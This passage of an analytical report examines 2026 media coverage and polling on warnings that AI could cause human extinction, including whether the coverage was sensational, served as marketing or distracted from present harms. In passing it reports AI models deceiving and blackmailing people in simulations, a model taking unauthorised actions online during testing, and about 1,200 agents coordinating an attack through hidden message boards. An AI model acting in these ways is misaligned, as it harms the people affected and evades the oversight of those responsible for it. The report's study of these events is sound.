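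The ratings also didn't require participants to choose between risks. Someone can give both biased software and human extinction ten out of ten, but an editor with one front page or a committee with time for one hearing must choose a subject. Asking people to rank the risks would come closer to that choice. Hoes and Gilardi did collect rankings and record whether people signed a petition, but their article gives results only for capability, likelihood and impact.

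*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, accepts that the experiments weigh against the claim that talk of extinction distracts individuals from documented harms. It leaves open whether such talk shifts funding, expertise or regulators' attention, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. Testing for such a shift would require records of grants, hearings and staff time.

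*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, questions the causal steps in the wider argument. In one version of that argument, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which distract from current harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the investment made people worry about extinction. It also questions whether more investment must reduce attention to current harms, because companies care about harms that damage their brands.

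These objections leave the argument unproven but don't show that it is false. The point about ChatGPT is also stronger for 2023 than for earlier years. Fear of what Google might build helped persuade OpenAI's founders to start another AI company, so worry about the danger did bring money into the field at least once.

In another experiment, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents to see which warnings move people to act. They argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection to their own lives. They say concern rises when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, so they have a professional interest in which messages succeed.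 If the paper is right, extinction warnings are less likely to crowd out public concern about everyday harms.

### Why the polls of 2026 do not form a trend

Unlike an experiment, which can isolate the effect of a headline, a poll can show what the whole public thinks after weeks of real coverage. Pollsters asked Americans about AI and the end of humanity several times in 2026, but rarely in the same way.

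| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 31 March to 2 April | 1,099 adult citizens | Concern that AI will cause the end of the human race | 18% very, 27% somewhat concerned |
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% likely |
| Politico/Public First | 13 to 15 September | 2,064 adults | Size of the risk that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
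| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September | 1,202 adults | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Six days to 5 October | 3,526 registered voters | Whether AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future | 62% yes |

Pollsters ask different questions about AI risk, so their results can seem to show fear rising even if nobody has changed their mind. Someone who consistently thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone would not tell The Argument, an American magazine, that extinction is likely. She might tell Public First that it is a moderate risk, and she would tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned, because a 5% chance of everyone dying is dreadful. She would also agree with Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control. A chart combining the first three polls would show fear rising from 27%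 in June to 63% in mid-September and 73% by the end of that month, but much of that rise could come from the differences between the questions.

"Concern" is the hardest of these words to interpret because it combines how likely people think something is with how bad they think it would be, so a person can be very concerned about an unlikely danger. Quinnipiac's question also has three qualifications: it is about *future* systems, they *could potentially* threaten survival, and a threat to survival need not end in extinction.

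The Politico figure of 63% combines three answers. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) lists them separately and shows that "moderate" was the most common. An editor who counted only people who saw at least a significant risk would have reported 37%. The news agency Anadolu's summary, in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), says that about two-thirds of respondents "warn of moderate risk", but 26% chose that answer and the rest of the two-thirds chose something worse.

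### Questions that pollsters repeated

The best evidence about September comes from Reuters/Ipsos, which had asked voters a similar question in August 2025. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that the share in October 2026, 62%, was roughly the same as in the earlier poll. Coxon's thread, the Hugging Face attack and several of the company announcements all came between the two polls.

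The poll could probably pick up changes in opinion, since the share who thought the government should not use AI to choose military targets rose from 49% to 57% over the same period. Most people had also heard the September news. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed reports that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Belief could still have fallen during the 14 months and recovered in September, since there was no reading just before the wave.

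Belief in the danger was also common long before 2026. In May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement, 61% of respondents told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could threaten the future of civilisation, according to Reason's *Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I* (2023). The wording differs too much to treat the two figures as a series.

Quinnipiac asked a different question over a shorter period. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025 (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*). In late September the figure was 53%, which *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) describes as little changed. The large rise therefore came before the wave of extinction coverage. This result also counts mildly against the distraction hypothesis, because three weeks of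 heavy news about extinction did not noticeably reduce people's expectation of everyday harm.

YouGov has the longest poll series on extinction itself, having asked Americans since 2023 how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Our World in Data, which publishes charts of two other YouGov series, notes that comparable long-run data on opinion about AI are rare.

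| Date | Sample | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | – | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | – | – | 37% |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

The first two rows come from YouGov (2023) and a second YouGov poll that November, and the 2024 figure comes from MarketingProfs. Both 2025 figures are from YouGov (2025), and the last figure is from YouGov (2026). Concern fell by about ten points between spring 2023 and late 2024, then rose nearly to its old level by April 2026. Both changes are too large to be due to chance alone.

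This curve matches the news only in part. YouGov took the first reading 12 days after the pause letter, and the lowest one came when politicians had largely stopped talking about extinction, but the recovery in early 2025 came without a wave of coverage comparable to that of 2023. Nobody has published monthly counts of extinction coverage for these years. The question's position in the survey also changed, from the last of three questions in April 2023 to the thirtieth in the published results in April 2026, after a long list of other harms. Most importantly, the series has no reading from after 8 September 2026, so it can't be used to measure the effect of the largest wave.

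A Pew Research Center poll series (2026) also ends before the wave. In June 2026, 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 50% a year before. The poll had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points, so opinion may not have changed.

All this is roughly what McCombs and Shaw would predict. People who already thought AI could end humanity had no need to change their minds in September, but they may have begun to see the issue as more important. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. But people can call any number of things important, and the article gives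 no earlier figure for comparison.

### A rise of three points

Reuters/Ipsos also asks whether AI is having a negative effect on society. In the poll that ended on 20 September, 39% said it was, up from 36% in August. News sites carried the result under headlines such as *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). The September figure was the highest so far, but the pollsters had only begun asking the question in March. A person can also think AI is having a negative effect on society without feeling anxious.

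The rise itself may be chance. A poll of 1,277 people gives a slightly different answer each time, even if the public's opinion stays the same, and a comparison of two polls contains the error of both. For two random samples of that size, the 95% margin on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 ÷ 1,277) ≈ 0.038

or about 3.8 percentage points. The difference of three points is smaller than that. If opinion had not changed at all, a gap of three points or more in either direction would still turn up about 12% of the time.

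The calculation assumes that the August sample was as large as September's, but The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* gives only the September figure. This makes little difference, because with 4,500 respondents in August the margin would still be about three points and the result would be borderline. Polls are also less precise than the formula suggests, because pollsters weight some answers more heavily to make the sample resemble the population. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll* gives the September poll's margin as three points. If August's was the same, the margin on the difference is about 4.2 points. The percentages are also rounded, so the unrounded gap could be anywhere from two to four points.

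Opinion may really have become more negative in those weeks, but the poll is weak evidence of that, and equally weak evidence that the coverage had no effect.

### Extinction compared with other worries

Americans worry less about AI causing human extinction than about almost every other effect of AI that pollsters mention. In April 2026, YouGov asked the same people to rate their concern about each effect on the same scale. While 45% were very or somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, 81% were concerned about misleading deepfakes, 81% about the loss of privacy, 76% about AI replacing human jobs and 72% about worse mental health. Three times as many people were very concerned about privacy as about extinction (54% against 18%), and 45% were very concerned about jobs. Differences in uncertainty are too small to explain these gaps, since 18% were unsure about extinction and 11%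 about privacy.

The survey did not ask about children, but another YouGov survey, about technology in general, found that 79% of respondents were concerned about children's development, 83% about privacy, and 41% that some technology would end the human race. YouGov also found in April 2023 that at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more Americans than AI did.

Fear about jobs has grown fastest. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. The rise is far outside the margin of error and happened without a wave of extinction coverage. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported growing concern among the young, much of it about work. Job loss was also the top fear among both Democrats and Republicans in a survey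 by Anthropic. The company has a stake in the subject, but YouGov conducted the poll, with nearly 52,000 respondents in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*.

People are much less worried about their own jobs. In April 2026, 36% of American workers were concerned that they would lose their job or some of their hours or pay because of AI. The share was 35% in July 2023 and barely changed in between. In the April 2026 survey, 74% said that neither they nor anyone they knew had lost work or pay to AI. Most of what people believe about AI and employment must therefore come from outside their own workplace, and the news is an obvious possible source.

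Data centres are harder to compare because pollsters ask about policy rather than worry. In March 2026, 65% of respondents opposed an AI data centre in their own community, mostly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. In October, 56% of voters wanted limits on building them. Privacy again ranked high in a Fox News poll of April 2026. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that 63% of voters thought AI hurt privacy and 56% thought it hurt job creation.

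Extinction still ranked below other concerns about AI after September's coverage. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of early October, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, while 62% thought it could put humankind's future at risk. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people who use AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents that act on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found more concern about people misusing AI, in a poll of 16 to 18 September. If extinction warnings do push out other concerns, they had done so too little to change that ranking by October. To measure a smaller shift, pollsters would have needed to ask the same questions in August.

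### Whether fear changes what people do

Many people who expect AI to do harm still use it. In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 67% of Americans had used AI at least a few times in the past month, while 42% expected it to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years. In YouGov's surveys, the share who used AI tools at least weekly was 32% in June 2025 and 37% in April 2026, while concern about extinction stayed about the same. The rise in use may be due to chance, but there is no sign that people were giving AI up.

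Regular users have a better opinion of AI. In June 2025, 51% of weekly users expected AI to be good for society and 27% expected it to be bad, whereas 47% of the whole public expected it to be bad. Anthropic's survey similarly found that people who use AI least were more afraid of job loss. Fear may keep some people away from AI, but it is just as possible that people who already like AI use it more, or that using it calms them. Knowing more about AI doesn't seem to reduce fear of extinction. In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of everyone.

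A person can fear extinction from AI and still use a chatbot, because one person quitting wouldn't affect whether anyone builds a superintelligence. Voting is a better test of that fear, because only governments could impose a slowdown on every company.

By that test, the fear was weak in early summer. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Since 25% of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI, only about 2% did both. So roughly a third of the voters who named AI thought extinction was likely, hardly more than among voters in general. The numbers are small and rounded, but they suggest that most voters who named AI were thinking of something other than extinction, such as jobs.

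It is harsh to say the other 25% "don't care", because a limit of two issues forces people to leave out things that matter to them. Someone who cannot pay this month's rent may reasonably put prices ahead of a catastrophe with no date. Jain's explanation is that the danger remains theoretical until people see it in their lives. He compares it to abortion, where polls did not show how badly overturning *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court had done it.

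Voters also had little choice between the parties on AI. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in early 2026, 33% thought neither party was adequate on the issue and another 24% saw little difference between them, according to The Washington Times (2026). The October poll by the Associated Press and NORC also found that few people thought either party had an advantage, even though about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. By contrast, voters who opposed a data centre could often find a candidate who agreed, because politicians from both parties were calling for a pause in construction.

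Support for a slowdown was broad in September, but it is easy to support something in a survey. In the Politico poll, 48% favoured a pause in AI development and 31% wanted development to continue. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. Neither question asked people to choose between AI and other issues they might vote on. The Argument did ask people to choose, but three months before Coxon resigned. If it asks again, agenda-setting theory predicts that the 6% figure will have risen.

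## Whether the coverage is sensational

Some reports of extinction warnings have been sensational, mostly because a headline changed what the speaker had said about the odds, the date or how people would die. Many critics go further and say that the warnings themselves are advertising, lobbying, a distraction, a panic or guesswork, and that reporters should have treated them that way. The accuracy of the coverage is a separate question from the merit of the warnings, since a newspaper can report a weak argument accurately.

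### A test for reports

A report is sensational if it makes a warning more alarming than its source did on any of four points: how likely the danger is, when it would come, how it would happen, and how far experts disagree about it. It is also sensational if it gives the warning more prominence than the evidence deserves. Anyone with the source can check the four points without knowing whether AI will kill us. Prominence is a matter of judgement, and fair-minded editors could disagree about it. A report that makes a warning less alarming than its source is inaccurate but not sensational.

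The *Daily Star*, a British tabloid, got two things wrong in a January 2023 headline. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) quotes it as saying that humans "could go extinct" when evil AI robots "rise up like the Terminator". The word "when" presents the uprising as certain, since "could" applies only to extinction. The headline also gets the mechanism wrong, because people who warn of extinction seldom expect AI to be evil. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, wrote in *Time* three months later that a superintelligence would more likely kill people because it was competent and had goals that conflicted with ours.

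*Time*'s cover of 12 June 2023, with the words "THE END OF HUMANITY", is a harder case. A cover line has little room for a probability or a mechanism, so it is fairer to compare it with the articles inside. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite one by the researcher Katja Grace, which had the much calmer title "AI Is Not an Arms Race". But the extinction statement was less than two weeks old, so a cover on the subject was reasonable even if its wording was not.

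In September 2026 reporters had the most trouble with dates. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) used "within the decade" and "within the next decade" a few lines apart, as if they meant the same. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) moved Evan Hubinger's estimate from the next ten years to 2030, and attributed it to a "whistleblower", the label the press had given Coxon. The columnist asked why anyone should pay into a pension if humanity had a one in ten chance of missing the next football World Cup. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, the risk before the World Cup of June 2030, about 3.75 years away, would be

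1 − 0.9^(3.75 ÷ 10) ≈ 0.039

or about 4%. On that assumption the mistake more than doubled the danger. Hubinger did not say how he would spread the risk, so his own figure for 2030 could be lower or higher. The column does much better on disagreement, because it gives most of its space to a sceptical philosopher and cites forecasts far below 10%.

Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* misstates the probability of human extinction. The full headline asks why companies can do nothing "despite knowing" that AI could kill all humans within the next decade, which presents one man's estimate as established fact. "Unable to do anything" is also wrong, since the article describes Anthropic's automated audits and safety tests.

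Some errors made the warnings milder. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* kept Coxon's date and his "could", but described self-improving superintelligence as an AI agent's ability to find and fix faults in its own code, which sounds like routine maintenance. Coxon had written of systems that could "hack anything" and acquire "real power and resources".

Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, from an Indian newspaper, largely avoids sensationalism. It gives the exact figure and period, explains that the estimate is Hubinger's own and not Anthropic's, and reports that he considers the risk from current models low. It describes experiments in which models deceived or blackmailed people in simulations, and adds that these don't show an immediate threat of extinction. It covers disagreement less well, because the experts it leads with (Hubinger, Coxon and OpenAI's chief scientist,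 Jakub Pachocki) are all worried insiders. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* is weaker still on disagreement. It lists nine researchers who warned of the danger within 72 hours, which doesn't show how many others disagree.

It is harder to settle whether September's warnings deserved so much space. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* points out that Coxon was a junior researcher, that others had said the same for years, and that the press showed little interest in where the claims came from. This is a fair criticism of the evidence, because neither Coxon's thread nor Hubinger's reply offered any new reason to expect extinction. But Hubinger, who was in a position to know, also disclosed that his company had no plan for aligning superintelligence, and that disclosure deserved a front page even if his 10% estimate did not.

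### Extinction as a sales pitch

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that a warning about AI can work as an advertisement even if it is sincere. He argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing seems more powerful than a technology that could kill everyone. The warning implies that AI capable of wiping out civilisation can also handle routine work such as answering emails.

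O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, argues that apocalyptic ideas help the industry raise capital. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suggested to the BBC that some of September's statements might reflect the companies' need for publicity before they sold shares, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Safety Researcher Warns AI Could Pose Existential Risk*. In her April 2026 Straits Times column, *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, Parmy Olson offers a reason such warnings might work as marketing. Studies since the 1940s have found that admitting a weakness can make an argument more persuasive, especially to educated or sceptical people.

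Olson's older example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI held back the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It then released larger versions in stages, and the full one in November. Olson writes that the only result was greater curiosity about OpenAI.

This case fits the charge fairly well. OpenAI had no product yet, but it set up a profit-making arm a month after the announcement, and Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in July, so it had reason to impress investors and recruits. However, the warning was about fake news rather than extinction, and the fact that little happened afterwards doesn't prove the warning was insincere. OpenAI couldn't know in advance how people would use the model, and delaying for nine months was an easy way to find out.

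Claude Mythos is a weaker example. In April 2026 Anthropic said this model could find unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers. It gave access only to selected companies, such as Apple and Amazon, and worked with technology firms to secure important software before any wider release. Anthropic publicised this with a polished video while preparing to sell shares, and limiting a product to a few large companies makes it sound desirable.

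But Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else, and software makers could check the flaws it reported. Olson admitted she could not judge the warning without seeing the model. Later events made the warning more credible. Eastern Eye mentions that Mythos 5, a later version, took unauthorised actions on the live internet while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing it. This suggests that Anthropic's warning about hacking was more than publicity, though none of it is evidence about extinction.

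Leaders of the biggest technology companies have mostly played down the risk of extinction, though they should have talked about it most if it sold AI. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid, Jeff Bezos called the idea overhyped in 2018, and Jensen Huang told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. Sam Altman became more optimistic as OpenAI grew. In February 2015 he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but by November 2023 he didn't think we would all go extinct. He may have talked up the danger to attract backers and stopped once it became awkward, or he may have changed his mind.

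Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that the warnings make terrible marketing because they invite hearings, pauses and doubts about share sales. Lennard (2026), a critic of the companies, notes in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that AI shares fell in the days after Coxon's thread. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) disagrees, claiming in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that investors put in billions more every time someone predicts the end of humanity. Lennard and Marcus could both be right, since shares can fall for a week during a decade of rising investment, but Marcus gives no evidence that the warnings, rather than ChatGPT's success, brought in the money.

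Serazio's own research also counts against the claim that companies talk about extinction deliberately to sell AI. He studied more than seventy commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurship and efficiency, along with ads suggesting that people let AI organise their book clubs and write their children's fan letters. So when companies choose and pay for the message, they seem to advertise convenience. Serazio could reply that investors need a different pitch from television viewers, and that narrower charge is plausible. Extinction talk probably does make AI look more powerful to some investors, whether or not anybody intends it to.

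The charge doesn't explain why people with no AI company to promote give the same warning, such as Yoshua Bengio, who has spent most of his career at a university, and Geoffrey Hinton, who gave up his job at Google. On 9 September 2026 Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that an estimate of more than 10% was "not unreasonable". Big Technology points out that people who speak out against AI companies can also gain from podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, but adds that this doesn't invalidate their warnings.

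The worry is also older than the AI companies. TechCentral.ie's *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* quotes Alan Turing, the mathematician who died in 1954, as saying on BBC radio that we should expect machines to take control. So the companies didn't invent the fear for publicity, though they may still profit from it.

### Rules that suit the industry

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that examines automated decision-making, published a detailed version of the lobbying charge in April 2026. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, begins with the American cigarette makers who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to respond to evidence that smoking was harmful by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril thinks AI executives do something new by pointing to a far larger future danger, which makes discrimination and deepfakes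 look small and implies that only AI's makers can control it.

His main evidence is a change in official language. He cites a 2016 American government document and a 2021 European Commission document, neither of which listed societal collapse among AI's risks. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the extinction statement and seconds later praised the voluntary rules American companies had designed. A few months later, by his account, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

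The sequence is suggestive, but the comparison with tobacco fails because lawsuits exposed the cigarette companies' own files, and Kayser-Bril has nothing similar for AI. He doubts that there was a secret plan and thinks executives saw that the story worked. A lawsuit did reveal private emails between OpenAI's founders, but they show the founders worrying about powerful AI before they had a company to protect. The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 kept rules for systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and added duties for makers of the most capable general-purpose models. Fear of future AI seems to have added rules to the Act more than it replaced others.

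In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, the technology journalist Karl Bode (2026) predicts that talk of existential risk will produce laws rather than prevent them, and that those laws will protect existing companies from competition. Strict rules can have that effect because a large company can afford auditors and lawyers that a new competitor can't.

A company that wanted such rules could have supported California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Their opposition suggests that these companies mostly want rules they can write themselves, such as the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. Reporters can check this charge for each proposal by asking which rule a company supports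 and how much obeying it would burden that company.

### Harms that get less space

Lennard, who writes for The Intercept, thinks it hardly matters whether executives believe their warnings. She argues that talk of existential risk lets them avoid addressing the harms AI already causes. She also finds the timing of the warnings suspicious, because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing among voters of both parties.

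Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, blames the press more. He writes that words such as "corruption" and "deregulation" were conspicuously missing from the coverage, and that reporters chased a fantasy while America's regulators stopped working. One of his examples of ordinary harm is automation that makes health care harder to get.

In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, Josh Marshall, the site's founder, writes that extinction makes everything else look trivial, including dangers that would be terrible by any normal standard. He asks what would happen if a rogue AI system took over the Pacific Northwest's electricity grid and locked everyone out. People can picture that, judge how plausible it is and ask whether engineers are building something faster than they can learn to control it.

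Marshall's advice is good, but the evidence doesn't show that readers stop caring about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this in their experiments, and extinction made up only a few per cent of AI coverage from 2022 to 2024. Neither finding covers September 2026, when editors had to leave some stories off the front page. Bode is probably right that stories about regulators lost space in those weeks, though nobody has counted them.

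The two subjects also overlap. Karen Hao, a journalist who covers AI, says in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that the long-term worries grow out of real short-term ones. Inspectors with the power to examine a company's models would help with both. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, in the left-wing American magazine The Nation, concludes that people should fear AI and regulate it aggressively, which is close to what Bode wants.

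Bode also misreports the warning he objects to, writing that Coxon expects software to gain "full human-level awareness". The parts of the thread that the press quoted are about hacking, power and resources, and don't mention awareness. Tegmark wrote in 2023 that if a superintelligence drove us extinct, it probably wouldn't be because it had become conscious. Like the *Daily Star*, Bode changes his source's account of how the harm would happen, but his version makes the warning easier to laugh at.

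### Another technology panic

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues use "technopanic" for an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology. They object to writers who describe AI in religious terms, as a godlike power or a sign of the end times, who keep mentioning *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, and who demand sweeping controls without considering the drawbacks. One of their examples is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues don't claim that AI is harmless.

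Frightening articles attract readers. Weiss-Blatt reports in Freethink that a *Guardian* article on worst cases for AI had five times as many readers as one on best cases, by its writer's own count. A *Financial Times* essay about "God-like AI" was the most read story on the newspaper's site that day. In a study of British headlines from early 2023, only 13% were about helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI.

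Earlier fears give the charge some historical support. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists four threats that people expected to destroy civilisation but which have not: nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming. TechCentral.ie cites 1940s newspapers that warned computers would turn people into "degenerate serfs". It also describes "grey goo", the engineer Eric Drexler's 1986 idea of tiny machines that copy themselves until they consume all life. Drexler later wished he had never coined the term. The article also cites George Gaskell of the London School of Economics, who wrote in 1999 that the volume of media coverage, not the underlying risk, predicted public fear.

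A run of failed predictions is weaker evidence than it looks. If one of the predictions of extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to list it, so survivors will only ever see the ones that failed. Some of the listed dangers were real. Nuclear war has not destroyed civilisation, but people had good reason to fear it during the Cuban missile crisis, and their fear helped persuade governments to limit the weapons. Palladium itself says that each prediction should be judged on its own reasoning. TechCentral.ie concedes that alarm from a technology's own architects is new and worth watching, though some of the physicists who built the atomic bomb also warned about it.

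The signs of a technopanic also describe how people write, which is a poor guide to whether they are correct. Yudkowsky's proposal is alarming, but whether it is unreasonable depends largely on how great the danger is, which we can't judge from his tone.

Weiss-Blatt's advice to reporters is more useful than the label. She wants them to ask who is giving a warning, which ideas shaped it and who pays for the speaker's work. She says reporters rarely mention that many of the groups behind the warnings belong to two overlapping movements, rationality and effective altruism, or that billionaires such as Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn have funded them.

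Readers should know this, and they should also know that Barkley works for the Abundance Institute, a think tank that promotes new technology. The dispute over Coxon's communications firm raised the same kind of question. The answers help readers decide how carefully to check a claim, but they can't show that it is false.

### Numbers without a method

Marshall doubts that anyone could calculate a figure such as Hubinger's "more than 10%". He describes a small community in which each researcher has a personal figure, below 10%, above 10% or above 50%, but nobody has a framework for calculating it. Big Technology warns that a percentage makes guesswork look like mathematics. Marcus accepts that Coxon can testify to what his colleagues believe, but sees little reason to think that AI researchers understand war or the wider world. He has never seen one explain convincingly how a hostile superintelligence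 would kill everyone.

Published forecasts vary widely. The Irish Times cites nine forecasters who in 2023 gave a 30.5% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200. It also cites superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, who gave a 0.38% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher interviewed for the column, concludes that we are "clueless".

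But these forecasters answered different questions. The 30.5% forecast covers an extra century and includes disasters that leave billions of people alive. The superforecasters put the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of the population at 2.1%, more than five times their figure for extinction, so the definition makes a large difference. They also made their forecasts in 2022, before ChatGPT. A wide gap would surely remain if everyone answered the same question on the same day, but these two figures don't show how wide.

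Even without a calculation behind it, Hubinger's figure, unlike Coxon's "could", shows that the speaker doesn't regard extinction as a remote possibility. Forecasters usually earn trust by making many predictions, so that others can check whether about one in ten of the events they rated at 10% came true. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction this way. But AI researchers could publish forecasts of nearer events, such as when a model will complete a certain research task without help, and readers could judge their accuracy by the results.

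Critics can't avoid such judgements either. Véliz calls predictions guesses, yet she thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. Marcus says in his title that AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030. His reasons, that superintelligence doesn't exist yet and that people are hard to wipe out, are sensible, but they are no more a calculation than Hubinger's. Nobody can show that the risk is negligible if it can't be quantified. Big Technology accepts this and says it would be unwise to discount the fears completely.

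### The evidence reporters ask for

Reporters usually want much more evidence before reporting that a product caused harm than before publishing an extinction warning. A newspaper that links a chatbot to a death is accusing a named company, whose lawyers may read the story, so its reporters seek out the family, the saved conversations and the company's response. In the Grok case, Reuters also tested the product. For an extinction warning, reporters need only confirm that the speaker holds the job he claims and said the words, so they can publish an accurate quotation without anyone having examined the claim.

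When Hinton endorsed the 10% estimate on *Newsnight*, according to Prospect, the presenter could only answer "Wow. Oh my god." If a guest had blamed a chatbot for a death, she would presumably have asked how he knew. Prospect also quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to how the news decides who counts as an expert. In her view, the press believes people in the industry too readily and ignores critics or puts them in a "sceptics box".

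The difference between covering a product harm and covering an extinction warning is not absolute, because early reports of a product harm often rest on one side's account in a lawsuit. Reporters covering an extinction warning can ask the speaker to name each step between today's models and human extinction, and to say which steps have already happened. They can also ask what the speaker expects to see within a year if the warning is right, and what would change their mind. They can then check the weakest step with an expert, such as a virologist if the warning depends on an engineered disease.

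If reporters waited for proof of every step, though, they would risk understating a real danger. The Nation recounts how the July attack on Hugging Face proved larger as investigators learned more. A month after the first reports, OpenAI and outside researchers disclosed that about 1,200 agents had coordinated the attack through secret message boards they had built. Anyone who had attributed it to a few stray programs in July had greatly underestimated the danger.

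Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers, wrote that the incident felt like more than 50% of the way to a full AI takeover, and that future swarms could be better at hiding their actions. Her 50% is no more methodical an estimate than Hubinger's 10%. But she had investigated what the agents did, so readers have more reason to take her opinion of that incident seriously.

### How to report a 10% chance of extinction

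A careful report would state whose estimate it is and whether the speaker's employer shares it. It would give the figure as he gave it, since "more than 10%" has no upper limit and "10%" is the mildest way to read it. It would name the last year of the period, the kind of AI involved, and the event (everyone's death, most people's or a permanent loss of control). Readers also need to know how he reached the number, whether it assumes that companies carry on at their present speed, how the deaths would come about, what informed critics say, and what he stands to gain or lose. Where he hasn't said, the reporter should ask him or tell readers that he left it out. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* managed several of these points on 9 September, including the exact words, the period and the fact that superintelligence is still theoretical. A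 fuller version would still fit in one paragraph:

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans by about 2036 at more than 10%. This is his personal judgement, without a published calculation, and Anthropic has not adopted it. He considers the risk from today's systems low, and his estimate concerns far more capable future ones. His post giving the estimate did not explain how people would die or whether he expects companies to slow down. In 2022 a group of superforecasters gave a much lower chance of extinction from AI, 0.38% by 2100. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI companies, doubts that their staff have the expertise to judge the risk. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public.
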